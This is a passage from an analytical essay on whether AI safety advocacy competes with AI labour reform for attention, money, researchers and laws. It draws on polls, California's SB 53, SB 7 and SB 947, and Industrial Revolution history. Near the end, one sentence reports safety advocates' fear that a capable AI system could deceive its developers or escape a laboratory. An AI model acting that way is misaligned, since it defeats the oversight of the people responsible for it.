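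In the largest of these surveys, the AI company Anthropic (2026) had YouGov ask 51,993 Americans about 20 possible harms in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% nationally. More people also worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". But respondents could select as many harms as they liked, so this survey has the same limitation as the headline experiments.

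The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in early summer 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't make AI a priority. Safety advocates may therefore persuade many people that extinction is likely without drawing much attention from other causes. Likewise, widespread worry about jobs doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

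In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to move them to action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Because they had to choose between messages, respondents could not rate all of them highly.

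Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality, a central concern of reformers, also did poorly, except among people aged 25 to 34.

The result suggests that when the two causes compete openly for the American public, jobs win. But the result depends on the wording, because three messages can't represent everything campaigners might say about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues believe the existential danger is real, and their strategy is to build support for regulation through concerns that people already have. A message can also win this contest without leading to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their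 own responsibility rather than a political matter.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement but stayed very low throughout, and the British summit hardly affected them. They rose again in August 2025, when news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot set off a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide". In that case, attention to an immediate harm seems to have drawn some attention to extinction as well.

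If so few people looked up extinction, the topic can't have drawn many searches away from reform. However, the search phrase is narrow, and someone worried about superintelligence might search for "Geoffrey Hinton" instead. Even if public interest is low, AI safety and reform could still compete for the attention of a minister or a foundation director, who may care about a subject few voters have heard of.

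### How to measure displacement directly

A direct test would give people something scarce to divide and follow them for longer than one sitting. Researchers could recruit several thousand users of a news app and randomly assign them to three groups for three months. The first group would see the usual ten stories a day. The second would see the same selection, but with a story about extinction replacing one unrelated to AI. The third would see the extinction story in place of one about AI and work.

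The app would record what people read. Each month they would also divide $100 of the researchers' money among real charities, including some that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose the first group gave $20 to charities helping workers affected by AI and $10 to AI safety. If the second group gave $18 to safety, the rest of its donations would show where the extra $8 came from:

| | AI and work | AI safety | Other causes |
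|---|---|---|---|
| First group | $20 | $10 | $70 |
| Second group, if safety crowds out reform | $12 | $18 | $70 |
| Second group, if other causes pay | $20 | $18 | $62 |
| Second group, if the causes are complements | $24 | $18 | $58 |

The third group would show the additional loss to reform when an editor drops a story about work to make room for one about extinction. The first group would provide a direct measure of what people would have done with the same money if the extinction stories had not appeared, which no existing study has.

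An app experiment couldn't show which stories editors drop in practice. To find out, a safety group could prepare its reports in advance and publish them in randomly chosen weeks, while researchers counted the articles about AI and work every week. Similarly, an advertising campaign like the Future of Life Institute's could start in some cities months before others, in a random order, so that researchers could compare local news, donations to workers' groups and letters to legislators in the meantime. Some effects would spread between cities through national news, making the comparison less clear.

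## Do money, researchers and laws move between the causes?

Grants, careers and laws are easier to trace than attention. A foundation can't give the same dollar to two charities, and a governor has to accept or reject each bill, while a newspaper reader can worry about extinction and layoffs at the same time. It is still hard to tell where a resource would otherwise have gone.

### Money

Reformers often say that safety advocates have better-organised backers. Bristow and colleagues report reformers' complaint that people who devoted their careers to algorithmic harms have struggled to attract funding. Reformers also say that safety advocates have been better at recruiting college students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions.

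Bristow and colleagues think that people disagree about whether the causes draw on the same money partly because they disagree about how likely AI is to escape control. The disagreement about AI may well make the dispute over money angrier, but resolving it wouldn't settle that dispute, because a donor has the same alternatives whether or not AI could ever escape.

Even a large funding gap wouldn't show that one cause's money came from the other, since many safety donors were never likely to pay for reform, as Krakovna argued. Effective altruists are probably more willing than most donors to move money from other causes into safety, but many of them would otherwise have given to global health. If one of them funded safety research instead of malaria nets, children in poor countries would lose out rather than workers threatened by AI.

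The two causes are more likely to compete for money in a state budget, because it pays for both. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made employers prove they had paid court judgments for unpaid wages. His veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), called the plan costly and duplicative and cited "limited resources and department capacity". Two weeks earlier he had signed SB 53, an AI safety law that gives new duties to the state's emergency office, its technology department and its attorney general.

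Labour reform can clearly lose when public money is short, but it is much less clear that it lost to AI safety here. Newsom objected that state agencies already worked together on unpaid wages, and he would presumably have made the same objection without SB 53. The most expensive proposal in SB 53 is CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, and even the planning for it cannot begin until legislators approve the money. Labour organisations would hold three of the 14 seats on the body that plans it.

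### Researchers

Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often they do in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics terms, then used a language model to check the matches, which left 6,442 relevant papers. They classed 2,874 as safety papers because they matched only safety terms, 2,959 as ethics papers because they matched only ethics terms, and the other 609 as mixed.

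Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one community. Roytburg and Miller's other figures imply that about half of collaborations would have done so if people had chosen collaborators without regard to field.

That is a wide gap, but 51% of the authors were mixed, meaning their papers matched terms from both lists. The published percentages are consistent with every collaboration being within safety, within ethics or between the two, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each to a side. Either way, the 83.1% probably overstates how separate the communities are.

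Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The conversation between the fields therefore seems to depend on a few people, but nearly all of this concentration arises because some researchers have a great many co-authors, which has little to do with safety or ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%.

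Another of their measures is better evidence of a divide. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps along such chains, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. So the separation is real, though smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

We can't tell whether two fields compete from how seldom their researchers write papers together. Dermatologists and marine biologists seldom do, and neither field is short of people because of the other. Two surgeons at the same hospital may write papers together and still compete for time in the operating theatre.

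The mixed authors are more relevant. They cast some doubt on Krakovna's view that people's values decide which cause they work on. If half of the regular authors have worked with the ideas of both, some of them could probably do either kind of research, and a good grant might decide which. The people best placed to bring the fields together are also the ones each field could most easily take from the other. (One paper with a single term from the other list was enough to make an author mixed, so many of them may lean heavily to one side.)

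The study covers little research on labour reform. Its ethics group is mainly about fairness, accountability and transparency, and the study leaves out journals, where most economists and sociologists of work publish. A sociologist who studies how scheduling software affects warehouse staff would probably not appear in it.

Finding out whether safety takes researchers from reform would require tracking people's careers rather than their papers. Suppose a safety fellowship has 200 well-qualified applicants and fills its 50 places by lottery. The later careers of the 150 who missed out would show what the 50 would have done without the fellowship. If many of the 150 end up auditing hiring software, the fellowship is drawing people away from reform, but if most take ordinary programming jobs, it is drawing away almost nobody.

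### Two California bills

In September 2025 California's legislators passed a safety bill and a labour bill within two days, and the same governor decided both.

SB 53 applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

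SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required employers to tell workers before using software to help make decisions about them. Employers couldn't have relied on the software alone to discipline or fire anyone, and workers could have asked for the data behind such a decision.

On 29 September, Newsom signed SB 53, a law meant to prevent catastrophes that hadn't happened. On 13 October he vetoed SB 7, which would have protected people from being fired by software. This looks very much like what reformers had warned about.

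SB 7 dealt with real problems. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that later replaced SB 7, describes a company that used cameras to monitor its delivery drivers. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some wrongly lost bonuses. Another product analyses staff surveys and personnel records to show an employer which groups of workers are most likely to unionise.

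SB 53 does almost nothing about such cases. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Lost wages aren't property damage, so layoffs wouldn't count, however many people lost their jobs. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so they wouldn't help an engineer who discovered a secret system for holding down pay.

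### Did one bill cost the other anything?

The legislature had time for both bills. The full Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 votes to 17 on 11 September, the date of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The next day the Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7, and the Senate gave SB 7 its final approval by 28 to 9.

Senators didn't treat the bills as alternatives either. The roll calls in two floor analyses, *SB 7* and *SB 53*, show that 25 of the 28 senators who voted for SB 7, the labour bill, had also voted for SB 53, the safety bill, in May. The other three had no recorded vote on SB 53. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, voted for each other's bills. All nine senators who opposed SB 7 had supported SB 53, which passed the Senate with no votes against. Legislators amended SB 53 after May, mostly to weaken it.

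The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7 and also supported SB 53, the safety bill. The Californian branch of SEIU, a large service workers' union, also supported SB 53, as did safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. Union leaders showed no sign of thinking that the safety bill would use up the governor's goodwill.

Newsom might still have felt that one fight with business was enough for the year. He gave three reasons for vetoing SB 7:

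- It would have required notices from any business using "even the most innocuous tools", instead of dealing with specific abuses.
- Its restrictions were too broad. For example, it would have stopped employers from relying mainly on customer ratings, which he thought could help to reward good workers.
- The state's privacy agency was about to introduce rules that partly covered the problem, and he wanted to see how well they worked first.

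He mentioned neither SB 53 nor catastrophic risk. His silence is weak evidence, because a politician who had decided that one AI law was enough would be unlikely to put that in writing. It is stronger evidence that he signed more than one AI law that year. In his message vetoing a bill on digital replicas of people, issued the same day as the SB 7 veto, he pointed to another law he had signed, which requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are artificial. He also didn't object to SB 7's cost to the state, although he raised the budget in many of his other vetoes.

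### Business opposition

A simpler explanation is that the labour bill would have imposed duties on far more businesses. In *Request for Veto* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and dozens of other groups asked Newsom to reject SB 7, including associations of hospitals, grocers, landlords, winegrape growers and car washes. They argued that the bill would cover even simple scheduling software, and that small firms might not know enough about the software they bought to write the required notices. They also objected that a company would have to investigate before dropping a contractor whom a customer had accused of unsafe behaviour.

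Newsom's first two reasons are close to the coalition's. The third, about the privacy agency, doesn't appear in its letter. CalChamber (2025) thanked him afterwards for having "heard the concerns" of the coalition. None of this proves that the lobbying changed his mind, since he could easily have found the bill too broad on his own.

SB 53 had business opponents too, but they were fewer and mostly from the technology industry. Some, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it outright. CalChamber and TechNet, which had both signed the letter against SB 7, said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. They objected to exempting smaller developers, which might also build dangerous models, and considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. But they acknowledged that recent changes had improved the bill.

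Those changes were large. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the amended bill, partly because it would require what the company and many of its competitors already did. SB 53 therefore applied familiar practices to a few rich companies. The requirements in SB 7 were new and covered employers throughout the state, including public ones.

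Newsom had other reasons to favour SB 53. After vetoing a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he commissioned the expert report on which SB 53 was based. Labour's bill had no comparable report to support it. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, Governor Newsom's office (2025) presented the law as a way to protect the public while the AI industry continued to thrive.

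Lobbyists' influence is also limited. CalChamber and TechNet had to divide their efforts between the two bills. If they saved their strongest objections for the one that affected more of their members, SB 7 may have made SB 53 easier to pass. Labour would then have helped safety without meaning to and got nothing in return. This is only a guess, but it illustrates how two bills can affect each other even when their supporters don't compete.

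### What happened in 2026

In February 2026 McNerney introduced a new version of the labour bill, SB 947, which he said addressed the governor's concerns, according to MLex's *California senator reintroduces No Robo Bosses Act after last year's veto* (2026). He dropped the advance notices to workers and job applicants and the limits on customer ratings. He kept the ban on relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. If an employer relied mainly on software for such a decision, a person would have to investigate independently, and the employer couldn't use a result the person failed to confirm.

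The Assembly passed it by 53 to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to Sen. McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on 30 September, along with several other labour bills on AI.

Over three years, the two causes had much the same experience:

| Bill | Cause | Who would have to comply | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety | Developers of the largest models | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Safety | Developers of the largest models, with lighter duties | Signed |
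| SB 7 (2025) | Labour | Employers using decision software | Vetoed |
| SB 947 (2026) | Labour | Employers using decision software, with lighter duties | Signed |

AI safety and labour each lost with a demanding bill and won a year later with a milder one. This fits the view that the governor rejected bills he thought asked too much of business, though four bills before one governor are a small sample. A rivalry between the two causes isn't needed to explain the pattern, and it would not easily explain why SB 947 succeeded when SB 53 was already law.

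Business groups also fought SB 947, complaining that it undid many of the concessions they had won on SB 7. Uber, Lyft and the state's hospitals, restaurants and farmers all opposed it. Newsom signed SB 947 anyway, so business opposition alone can't explain his decisions on the two bills.

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Newsom is widely expected to run in 2028, and that September he had visited South Carolina, the first state to vote in the Democratic primary. He signed seven of the bills and vetoed two that would have protected health workers.

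Besides covering dismissals, the new laws ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the use of AI to monitor or predict workers' emotions (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with software that scored her empathy.

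Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 7 even without SB 53, because he objected mostly to parts of SB 7 that McNerney later removed. If SB 53 did cause the veto, it delayed protection for California's workers by about a year and, for now, left them without a right to advance notice, which matters to anyone dismissed by software in the meantime.

The unions' success also suggests why labour may be the stronger competitor when both causes seek the same politician's support. A federation of unions can offer a candidate endorsements and volunteers in return for signing a bill. Safety groups can offer expert advice and some campaign money, but they have far fewer members to canvass for a candidate. A governor with national ambitions would have little reason to neglect the unions because of a warning about superintelligence.

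### New York and a broader test

Safety bills can be weakened substantially without reformers playing any part. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law similar to SB 53, set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones when the legislature passed it in 2025. By the time the state opened registration for developers, ahead of the law's start on 1 January 2027, the maximum for a first violation was $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). SB 53's maximum fine was also cut tenfold, under pressure from business groups, while unions supported the bill.

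A broader test would compare how labour bills on AI fare across many states, in years with and without a prominent safety bill. If safety bills use up legislators' time or goodwill, labour bills should fail more often in the years with a safety bill. But a state that takes up a safety bill is probably more willing to regulate AI in general, so its labour bills might do well even if the safety bill lost them some votes. Researchers could partly allow for this by following the same legislators across years and recording which bills died because a committee ran out of time. Bills that never get a hearing would be the most informative, because veto records leave them out.

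## How the Industrial Revolution is used as an analogy

Between about 1760 and 1850, British manufacturers replaced much of the hand work in cloth-making with machines, powered first by water and later by steam. People on every side of the AI debate cite this period but draw opposite lessons from it. Labour reformers say workers suffered for decades, so protections must come early, while optimists think alarm is misplaced because, in their view, things turned out well. Some people who take AI risk seriously worry that nobody alive at the start could have steered the outcome, in which case early work on AI may be futile too. Pope Leo XIV compares AI with the conditions that led an earlier pope to defend factory workers.

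The comparison also appears in AI safety terminology. Open Philanthropy defines "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

A comparison between two periods can hold despite many differences, as long as its conclusion doesn't depend on them. Weavers in 1810 worked by candlelight, for example, but that doesn't affect whether a machine could replace them. Most of them also couldn't vote, and that matters a lot to whether Parliament would help. A difference can also strengthen a conclusion. If AI spreads faster than the power loom did, workers will have less time to change jobs, which strengthens the case for protecting them early.

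### Engels' pause and the weavers

Reformers often cite Engels' pause, the decades of early British industrialisation when output per worker grew much faster than wages. It is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of industrial Manchester.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use the story of handloom weavers, who suffered one of the worst losses of the Industrial Revolution, as a warning about AI. Spinning machines helped the weavers at first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Many people who had spun at home lost that work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand. Weaving was easy to learn, so former spinners took it up. Between about 1780 and 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

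Then factory owners began to install power looms. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two of them could do up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. These are Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for the cotton industry, in old pence (240 to the pound):

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
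| Their weekly pay | 121d | 124d |
| Average pay of both groups | 200d | 108d |

In 1835 a parliamentary committee worked out how much food a weaver's weekly income would buy. Averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, the amount fell from 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825. Some weavers stayed in the trade because they hated factory discipline, but most had no better work available. In 1820 the factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving.

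The power loom can't explain the whole collapse in handloom weavers' pay. Rates for muslin at Bolton were already falling after 1800, and in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline, since the number of weavers had grown by 70% between 1788 and 1806. AI could also lower pay by crowding workers into other occupations. If thousands of translators retrain as teaching assistants, teaching assistants' pay may fall even though no software can do their job.

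### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, probably formed his first opinion of machinery during the weavers' good years. His *Principles* of 1817 didn't mention that machines might harm workers, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter to the book saying he had changed his mind. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* quotes his warning that the same cause that raises a country's net revenue may "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer".

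Ricardo had heard this argument from the economist John Barton in 1817 and rejected it, so Acemoglu and Johnson think that events persuaded him. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief while the weavers' protests were growing. That August, cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and up to 18 people died. There is no record of exactly what changed Ricardo's mind, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. The historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors read the new chapter more hopefully, and think Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving and, eventually, the demand for labour.

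His first opinion was right about spinning and wrong about weaving, and Acemoglu and Johnson explain why. Employers hire based on how much one more worker would add. Suppose a mill's machines make 1,000 yards of cloth a day with two people minding them. Output per worker is high, but a third minder would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise wages. Workers gain when cheaper production creates enough other work, as spinning machines did for weavers, or when new technology gives people new tasks. New tasks became common only with the railways of the 1830s, and widespread only after about 1850.

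Even then, workers need the power to claim a share. Acemoglu and Johnson take this part of their argument from E.P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* described how factory owners imposed long hours and close surveillance on people who had once controlled their own day. Workers could not legally bargain collectively, and before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote.

### How long did workers wait?

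Historians agree that handloom weavers' pay collapsed but disagree about what happened to everybody else's. Acemoglu and Johnson report four estimates of real wage growth across the economy between 1770 and 1833: 8%, 13%, 21% and 40%. The two lowest use the same farm wages and differ only in how prices are measured. Even the highest amounts to only about half a per cent a year. Acemoglu and Johnson judge that wages were largely flat from the end of the 1700s to 1820 and probably didn't start rising until some time in the 1830s.

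In December 2025 ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, published *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, which attacked the idea of a pause. It blamed much of the hardship on bad harvests and debt from the Napoleonic Wars. It also cited one study that found large material gains after 1820 and another that found little change in workers' share of income between 1820 and 1870. Both studies can correct an overly gloomy account of the two decades after 1820, but the weavers had already lost more than half their pay by the time the studies begin.

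ITIF's best argument is that there was little new wealth to keep from workers, because output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. At 0.4% a year, output per worker would have grown by about 29% between 1770 and 1833. If wages grew by 8%, they still fell well behind output. If they grew by 21%, the gap was modest, and if they grew by 40%, there was no pause over the period as a whole. The size of the pause therefore depends heavily on which wage estimate is right.

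This argument is less reassuring about AI than ITIF intends. If workers gained little because early machines produced little extra wealth, we can't infer from the weavers' century who would benefit from a technology that produced a great deal. ITIF also says that anything Engels wrote deserves deep scepticism because of the suffering his followers caused. But the wage estimates come from later economic historians, so his politics have no bearing on them.

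ITIF was replying to James Pethokoukis, a techno-optimist who had described Engels' pause in the *Washington Post*. He feared that politicians would not tolerate another long delay and would slow innovation instead. An AI enthusiast might therefore support early help for workers to protect the technology from a backlash.

In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, a *Financial Times* column, O'Connor finds the dispute over wages perplexing. The data are patchy, and Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so she sees little reason to expect wages to behave the same way again. Wage figures also leave out much of what people fought about, including child labour, working hours and independence. A worker whose toilet breaks are now timed by software could fairly complain even if her pay had risen.

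O'Connor's point about institutions is a good reason not to predict another pause of the same length, since workers can now vote, join unions and claim benefits. But however long the pause lasts, the case for early protection requires only that some people will lose their livelihoods before new work appears, and that help will arrive too late if governments wait for proof. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 was 69 by 1850, around when prosperity became widely shared.

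The weavers' history is less helpful for judging which protections would work. Even a strong union could hardly have kept handlooms competitive with machines several times as fast, though it might have won the weavers compensation or a slower introduction of power looms. Unemployment insurance would probably have helped more, because it doesn't require the old trade to survive.

### The Luddites

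In the 1810s, groups of textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England broke into workshops at night and smashed machines. They called themselves Luddites after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who may not have existed. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* attributes the Luddites' defeat mainly to their small numbers. The textile industry employed as many as a million people, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites. Most were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships in trades that had once had some legal protection. Unskilled workers were used to hardship, and most of the public wanted cheaper cloth. The article predicts much the same with AI, since cheap legal software is bad for junior lawyers but good for everyone who pays legal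 fees.

The prediction depends on which workers lose out. Transformer acknowledges that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, writers and accountants, who are far more numerous than they were in 1812 and have great influence over politics and the press. It still doubts that they can block AI permanently, and few groups of workers have ever done that to a technology.

Reformers don't have to block a technology, though. The unions behind California's SB 947 left employers free to buy decision software but restricted how they could use it to dismiss people. The Luddites' defeat is evidence against trying to stop machines by force, without votes or many allies, but it is much less relevant to a union that can help elect a governor.

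### "It turned out well last time"

Optimists point out that over the past two centuries, new technology has created more jobs than it has destroyed, and that people in industrial countries now live far longer and more comfortable lives than the weavers of the Industrial Revolution did. When cars arrived, carriage makers and stable owners lost their trades, but motels and the oil industry hired people in their place. Optimists expect AI to cause some disruption and then make nearly everyone better off, so they see little reason for alarm about either a jobs crisis or a catastrophe.

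The blog Jabberwocking replies that there has been only one real Industrial Revolution, and we can't predict from one good result how every later revolution will go. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how weak that evidence is. If we start with no idea how likely a good outcome is and then see *s* good outcomes in *n* cases, we should put the chance of another at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). One good outcome in one case raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, which still leaves a one-in-three chance of a bad one.

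An optimist could add electricity, cars, computers and other inventions to the list. Ten successes in ten cases would give a probability of 11/12, but only if all ten are comparable to AI. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) argues that scale matters more than recency when choosing a precedent. The machines of 1750–1850 replaced human muscle and dexterity on a scale that may not have been matched since, whereas early digital technology mostly helped people do their jobs. If AI replaces a large part of human thinking, the list may have only one useful precedent, the first Industrial Revolution.

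Our verdict on the Industrial Revolution also depends on when we judge it. Anyone who judged it in 1830 would have had good reason to call it a disaster for many of those closest to it. The cotton towns around Manchester grew quickly, and in parts of Manchester 33 privies served 7,095 people, or one for every 215. Death rates rose from the 1820s. The economic historians Schneider and Vipond complain that writers on the future of work rely on simplistic accounts of the period and so become too hopeful.

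Conditions eventually improved partly because alarmed people pushed for reform. Knowable Magazine lists some of the reforms that followed the weavers' collapse. The industrial cities gained seats in Parliament in 1832, the Factory Act of 1833 brought in inspectors to enforce limits on child labour, and the repeal of the Corn Laws in the 1840s made food cheaper. Economic growth might have raised living standards without these reforms, but improvements that resulted from reform are not evidence that the reformers' alarm was unfounded.

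A record of good outcomes has a further weakness as evidence about existential risk. A technological revolution that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back on it, so anyone who consults the record will find that humanity survived. The record can still provide some evidence about lesser disasters, because they leave survivors who can describe them.

### What could anyone have done in 1780?

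Garfinkel (2018) used the same history in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* to question a popular argument for working on AI. His London audience was mostly effective altruists, many of whom reasoned that the far future matters most, that technology will greatly change it, and that AI will probably change it more than other technologies will. They concluded that working on AI was a good way to influence the future.

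Garfinkel broadly accepted the premises but doubted the conclusion. The steam engine and the wheel changed the world, yet it is hard to think of anything their early users could have done to make the long-term results foreseeably better. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to go well for people living today might have had almost no way to help. In Garfinkel's terms, a development can be important without giving people leverage over it. To have leverage, they must find an issue that could be settled in more than one way, that will stay settled, and whose good and bad outcomes they can tell apart in advance.

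Other effective altruists have asked what someone living earlier, in 1720, could have done to "align" the Industrial Revolution, but nobody seems to have studied the question seriously.

People in 1780 did understand part of what was happening. Cotton spinners had noticed that the effects of a machine depend partly on who owns it, which is close to what Meredith Whittaker says about AI. They told a parliamentary committee, which reported that year, that the small spinning machines called jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the patent machines were generally "in the Hands of the Rich" (quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson).

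People in 1790 could have changed some things too. Parliament decided who could vote and whether workers could bargain together, and over the following century it changed the law on both. Someone who won either reform in 1790 would have helped people within his own lifetime. It is much harder to say whether he would have made the 21st century any better, because the reforms eventually came without him.

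So Garfinkel's argument weakens the case for work aimed at the far future more than the case for labour reform. A reformer who wants warehouse workers to have safer jobs next year doesn't need her success to last for centuries, and neither does a safety researcher who wants to prevent an accident in the next decade.

Slavery may be the best counterexample to Garfinkel's claim about 1780. The American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, and enslaved people did much of the work. Acemoglu and Johnson cite research on the lasting damage slavery did to political institutions. Campaigners who tried to end slavery in the 1780s were working on a problem whose outcome was undecided and would have lasting effects, and they could tell which outcome was better without foreseeing railways or factories.

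This example supports the reformers' case more than the safety advocates'. The campaigners opposed a cruelty that anyone could see, and ending it also brought the long-term benefit. People in 1780, by contrast, could not have known that burning coal would warm the climate. If AI is similar, the best way to influence the distant future may be to deal with the worst injustices of the present. But one case can't establish that as a rule, and it would be poor advice if AI's greatest danger turned out to do little visible harm beforehand.

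Garfinkel himself didn't conclude that AI safety was futile. He examined three ways in which AI might do lasting damage:

- **Instability.** Competition over AI could lead to war between great powers, although even a fairly large war might not alter the distant future.
- **Lock-in.** Decisions about AI could become permanent, but he found few historical examples of people locking in something for centuries and knowing in advance that it was good.
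- **Accidents.** Engineers already had trouble making AI systems behave as intended, and failures could get worse as the systems became more powerful. He thought the published arguments for an accident that ends civilisation relied too heavily on abstract concepts and toy examples.

Garfinkel still ranked AI safety and governance well above most other areas, because they offered at least plausible ways to help and fewer than a hundred people were working on them with the long term in mind. The second reason has weakened as the field has grown. In a later chapter, *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) also concluded from history that widely used technologies usually transform society very gradually. He added that AI able to replace human labour in most domains would probably bring a period of unusually profound change.

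### Preparing for the next stage only

Schneider and Vipond also imagine someone in the 18th century. They write that an economist in 1750 with excellent recent data and modern statistical methods could not have predicted the following century, because nothing comparable had happened in the recent past that the economist was studying. They conclude that people who study AI should look at older and larger changes, not that forecasting is useless.

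Narayanan and Kapoor take a position in between. They think it would have been useful, at the start of the Industrial Revolution, to imagine an industrial world and prepare for it, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They take the same approach to AI, describing a world in which it is much more advanced than today but people still control it, and they decline to speculate about what comes afterwards. They expect to be better able to prepare for the next stage once that world arrives.

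This works if the stages come slowly enough, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer historical evidence that they will. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. Large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised people. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. According to a feature in the IMF's magazine (2025), the full economic effects of AI are also likely to take time, even if it comes to rival steam or electricity.

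Slow adoption gives labour reformers a strong reason to expect some warning. An employer can't replace its accountants until it has changed its procedures and learned to trust the software, and unions can see much of this happening. However, the weavers' pay fell long before power looms made most cloth, so harm can come before adoption is widespread. Legislators would still have had time to act if they had wanted to.

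For AI safety, the argument depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks arise mainly when people use AI, rather than while companies develop it. A power loom could not lower anyone's wages until someone put it to use. Safety advocates fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could deceive its developers or escape from a laboratory before any customer had bought it, in which case slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection. The history of electricity can't settle this disagreement, because electric motors could not deceive their makers or escape.

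### Leo XIII and Leo XIV

In 1891 Pope Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a letter setting out Church teaching) that defended workers' right to a living wage and to form associations. When Robert Prevost became pope in May 2025, he told the cardinals he had chosen the name Leo mainly because of this encyclical. He presented AI as a social question, much as a labour reformer would, saying it posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

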